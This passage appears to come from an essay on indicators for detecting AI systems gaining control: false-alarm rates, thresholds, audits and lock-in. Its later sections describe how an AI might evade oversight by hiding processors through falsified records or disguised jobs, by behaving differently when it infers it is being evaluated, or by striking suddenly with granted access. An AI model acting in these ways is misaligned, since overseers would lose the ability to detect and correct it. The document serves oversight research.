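As in the example of the trading agents, N is the number of models and ρ is their average correlation. Twenty models are equivalent to about seven independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and to about two if ρ is 0.5. Models from different companies could still be highly correlated if they were trained on much of the same text. An examiner could estimate ρ by giving all twenty models the same loan applications and recording how often they made the same unusual choices.

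Copies of one model may also be less united than they look. A million copies could work for a million people who want different things, and two of them might negotiate against each other over the price of a car. They would act together against their users only if something outweighed their instructions, such as a goal they had all acquired in training or a secret loyalty. The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that agents can cooperate without permission, but about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join it.

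An alternative is to measure who can settle a decision. A decisive coalition is a group that can determine the outcome whatever everyone else wants, and it is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

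For example, if a committee of three people decides by majority, any two of them form a minimal coalition. If the committee then gives votes to two AI systems, a majority takes three votes out of five, and only one of the ten minimal coalitions consists entirely of people. If the two systems are copies of one model and always agree, any person who sides with them wins, and people can overrule them only if they are unanimous. AI has 40% of the votes whether or not the two systems always agree, so its share of votes would not show whether they do.

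Moon and Boudreaux also describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything, and analysts can use it as a fixed point to measure how far away it is. But lists of who can vote don't cover one of the three ways Moon and Boudreaux think AI could erode human agency, because an AI system with no vote could still choose which options reach the committee.

### How often would an alarm be right?

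Even a fairly accurate indicator would give mostly false alarms if the danger were rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in any year there is a 2% chance that AI systems are building up dangerous amounts of power, and that an indicator detects 90% of these build-ups but also gives a false alarm in 10% of safe years.

Over 1,000 such years, there would be about 20 build-ups, and the indicator would detect 18 of them. It would also give false alarms in 98 of the 980 safe years, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct.

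Adding a second indicator of the same quality could help or hurt, depending on the rule for combining the two. The table assumes that their errors are independent.

| When the alarm sounds | Build-ups caught, out of 20 | False alarms in 980 safe years | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator is high | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| Either of two is high | 19.8 | 186 | 9.6% |
| Both are high | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62.3% |

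Requiring two indicators to rise before raising an alarm gives far fewer false alarms than relying on one, but misses almost twice as many build-ups of AI control. The reduction in false alarms would be smaller in practice, because a popular new agent could raise the AI share of payments, code and purchasing at once. The second indicator should therefore be of a different kind. For example, a rise in payments by agents would be more worrying if staff were also catching fewer planted errors.

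An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be useful, since it raises the estimated probability of a build-up from 2% to nearly eight times that. A £10 million investigation that would stop any real build-up would be worth the money on average if a build-up would do more than about £64 million of damage. Switching off every bank's agents would cost far more, so it would need stronger evidence. People who had experienced two or three expensive false alarms might ignore the next one.

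Nobody knows how often an indicator would raise a false alarm or detect a real takeover. Because AI systems have never taken over, analysts could estimate the false alarm rate by applying the indicator to past years, but they couldn't estimate the detection rate that way. Exercises in which a test agent secretly gathers resources would help, though a real system might behave differently.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

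The economist William Nordhaus set a precedent for stating the signs of a dramatic change in advance. He defined an economic singularity as a point at which advances in computing and AI make the economy grow by more than 20% a year. His working paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, uses a growth model to work out what should happen as the economy nears that point. For example, productivity and wages should rise faster, machine prices should fall faster relative to wages, and computers and software should make up more of the capital stock.

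Nordhaus applied seven tests to US data up to about 2013. Five were negative. The other two were positive because capital's share of income was rising and information capital was becoming a larger part of all capital. Software, for instance, rose from 0.7% of private assets in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012. He extrapolated both trends and found that, even on those trends, a singularity was at least a century away. He had stated the tests and the expected direction of each, so other researchers could repeat them later and see whether the answer had changed.

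Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* is now a live version of the tests Nordhaus published in 2021. It follows 12 US indicators, updated monthly, and keeps three of his six tests. Even a sign stated in advance can turn out to be ambiguous, as with one of the tests the lab dropped. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, but the lab thinks the ratio of capital to output would eventually fall, because each machine would produce more and more.

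The lab rates each indicator by a fixed rule. It fits a trend to data up to 2019, then simulates how the indicator might have varied since then if its underlying level had stayed where it was in 2010. It compares the average for the past year with these simulations. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation. One from the 80th to the 95th counts as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th counts as evidence against transformation.

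On 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence of transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. Chance alone would put about 2.4 of the 12 at or above the 80th percentile if their underlying levels had not changed since 2010. However, the two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were both rising long before today's AI systems existed. The lab deliberately counts a continuing trend as evidence, and concludes there is no decisive evidence. Growth in output and productivity, where a transformation should be most obvious, was close to normal.

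Ratings with sharp cut-offs can change even when little has happened. The June edition of *Tracking the economic singularity* rated real interest rates as neutral, and the July edition rated them as mild evidence, although the lab's comment on them stayed the same.

Neither set of tests measures control, because growth could reach 20% a year with people directing all of it, and AI systems could gain control of a stagnant economy. But the same method would also work for tracking control. A safety institute could choose its indicators of AI control, publish the direction it expects them to move and the cut-offs, and keep all of these unchanged for several years.

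### Deciding in advance what to do

A threshold is little use if nobody has agreed what should happen when an indicator crosses it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. For slower changes, the post *I started with a workplace question* says researchers still have to develop thresholds for AI's influence on important decisions.

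An agreement would need to name the data source, the person who checks it, the action, the deadline and the conditions for returning to normal. It could also respond in stages, so that a false alarm led to a test rather than a shutdown. An electricity company and its regulator might agree on something like this, with numbers that are only examples:

| Reading | What the company must do |
|---|---|
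| AI operates more than 5% of switches without approval | Let an outside examiner run a planted-error test within 30 days |
| Staff miss more than half of the planted errors | Give AI no new permissions until staff pass another test |
| Staff fail again, or need over 12 hours to take back control | Return half of the switches to staff within 90 days |

For areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest a different kind of threshold, a minimum number of people in any group that can settle a decision. On the committee with two AI votes, requiring at least two people in every winning majority would stop one person from winning with only the model's support.

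Companies would find such agreements easier to keep if their competitors had to follow them too. A bank that handed half its lending decisions back to people might lose customers to banks that didn't. A regulator could avoid this by applying the same threshold to every bank, but it would have to resist pressure from the whole industry to raise the threshold as banks approached it.

### Hidden holdings and sudden attacks

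A capable system with bad aims might hide its holdings, and published totals are far too imprecise to reveal them. Epoch AI's high and low estimates of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025 differ by about 4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what OpenAI used. An AI system could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents without making the global estimate look wrong.

Auditors would have a better chance inside a single company, where they can compare records from independent sources. Every processor uses electricity, appears in an inventory and should be running a job that somebody requested. To hide its use of a processor, an AI system would have to falsify several records or make its own work look like an approved job. The comparison would be much less reliable if one AI system kept all the records, so the loss of a company's last independent records might be an early warning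 sign.

Companies could test whether the indicators reveal concealment by telling an agent to hide a few processors and seeing whether auditors found them. The worry about concealment would be justified if auditors kept missing them while the official figures looked normal. If auditors found nearly all of them, even when the agent was as capable as the systems in use, the indicators would deserve more trust. An agent might still hide things better in real life than in a test. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they inferred they were being evaluated.

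A system might also wait until people had connected it to enough important equipment, then use all that access at once, without needing to accumulate anything itself. Or it could break into other organisations' computers within hours, and a monthly figure would arrive after the attack was over. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

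Measures of access would be more useful than measures of wealth against a sudden attack. Before a system has touched any switches, accounts or machines, examiners can count how many it could reach. They can also simulate attacks in which a system starts with only its normal permissions. Tracking resources could still give some warning if every successful attack in these simulations first required weeks of collecting money, credentials or computing power, but it would offer little protection if a system could cause lasting damage within a day.

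### Figures that arrive too late

Dependence on AI might become too expensive to reverse before the statistics showed how far it had gone. The level at which an alarm should sound depends on how fast the share is growing and how long people take to respond:

warning level = critical level ÷ (yearly growth factor)^(years of delay)

Suppose that reversal becomes too expensive once AI controls 40% of an activity, that AI's share doubles every year, and that people need a year to act. If the data are up to date, the warning has to come when they show a 20% share. If the data are two years old, the total delay is three years, so the warning has to come when they show 5%, a level that would worry few people. Quarterly or fortnightly surveys would therefore give people much more time to act than an annual survey with slow results, even if their answers were less precise. The main weakness of this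 calculation is that nobody knows the critical level.

Economic data are especially slow to confirm a change. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, saw signs of a revival in US productivity but cautioned that several more periods of growth were needed to confirm it. He also found a small group of heavy users automating whole processes with AI agents, while many businesses made minimal use of AI. An average across all businesses would hide that group for some time. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup #2* also relays the view that many standard measures will capture AI's economic impact poorly.

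People can act before the figures are conclusive. On 13 July 2026, Brynjolfsson and other economists called in a statement for urgent preparation for a transformation, although the Stanford tracker's update twelve days earlier had found no decisive evidence of one. The statement's signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Some preparations, such as keeping staff who can do the work without AI, cost relatively little and would also be useful in an ordinary power cut.

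Loss of influence in one area could also make it harder to recover influence in another. According to The Decoder's summary, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy, and that this cycle continues until the loss of influence is effectively irreversible. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, for example, its politicians might hesitate to restrict them. Moon and Boudreaux note theories that people could reach a point where they no longer have the skills, institutions or political standing to take back control of decisions.

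Indicators could measure lock-in more directly by tracking how hard it would be to return control to people, rather than whether the AI share has reached some level. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The worry about lock-in would gain support if drills for returning to manual operation took longer each year, experienced staff left and regulators repeatedly postponed limits they had announced. It would lose support if organisations that used AI for most of their work could still return to manual operation within days, and if governments had recently imposed restrictions that large AI users opposed.

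### Decisions relabelled as human

Any threshold that triggers restrictions gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Suppose stricter rules apply to any company that automates more than half its decisions. A company that makes 100,000 decisions a month and automates 70,000 of them could have an employee click "approve" on 21,000 of those. It would then report that only 49% were automated.

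Staff records would make this hard to hide. The company now claims that people make 51,000 decisions a month. At four minutes each, that would take 3,400 hours, or about 21 full-time employees. If only three people do the work, they have about 34 seconds for each decision. Some decisions may need no more than that, so an examiner should run a planted-error test before accusing anyone.

If the reported share of human decisions jumped in the month the rules took effect, but review hours and corrections stayed the same, the company probably changed only the labels. If hours and corrections rose too, the threshold may have made people more involved. Regulators could reduce the temptation to mislabel decisions by penalising false labels more heavily than high AI shares, and by not telling the company in advance which decisions they will test.

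### AI as a normal technology

A rising AI share might not be cause for alarm. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, because organisations and institutions take time to change. They expect poorly controlled systems to be too unreliable to make much business sense, and they think a growing share of human work will consist of directing and overseeing AI. People could keep control without approving every action, by restricting what systems are permitted to do, monitoring them and building in fail-safes. On this view, a warning triggered whenever AI's share of an activity passed 50% would mostly identify successful products.

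Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands offers some support for this, since an automatic check caught far more of them than people did. But commercial pressure encourages a company to prevent only the failures it notices and has to pay for. A bank has good reason to fix a model that loses money, but much less reason to care if every bank relies on similar models and the country can no longer change how lending works.

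Researchers could test the normal-technology view by following the same organisations for several years as they hand more work to AI. Suppose two companies each raise the AI share of their decisions from 20% to 60%. At the start, staff at both catch 80% of planted errors, so the control share is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. At the first company, better tools raise the catch rate to 85%, and the control share grows to 9%. At the second, experienced staff leave and the catch rate falls to 30%, so the control share reaches 42%. If most companies resembled the first, and could still change the AI's goals and switch it off, Narayanan and Kapoor would probably be right. If most resembled the second and kept expanding their use of AI because it was profitable, the market would not be providing the control they expect.
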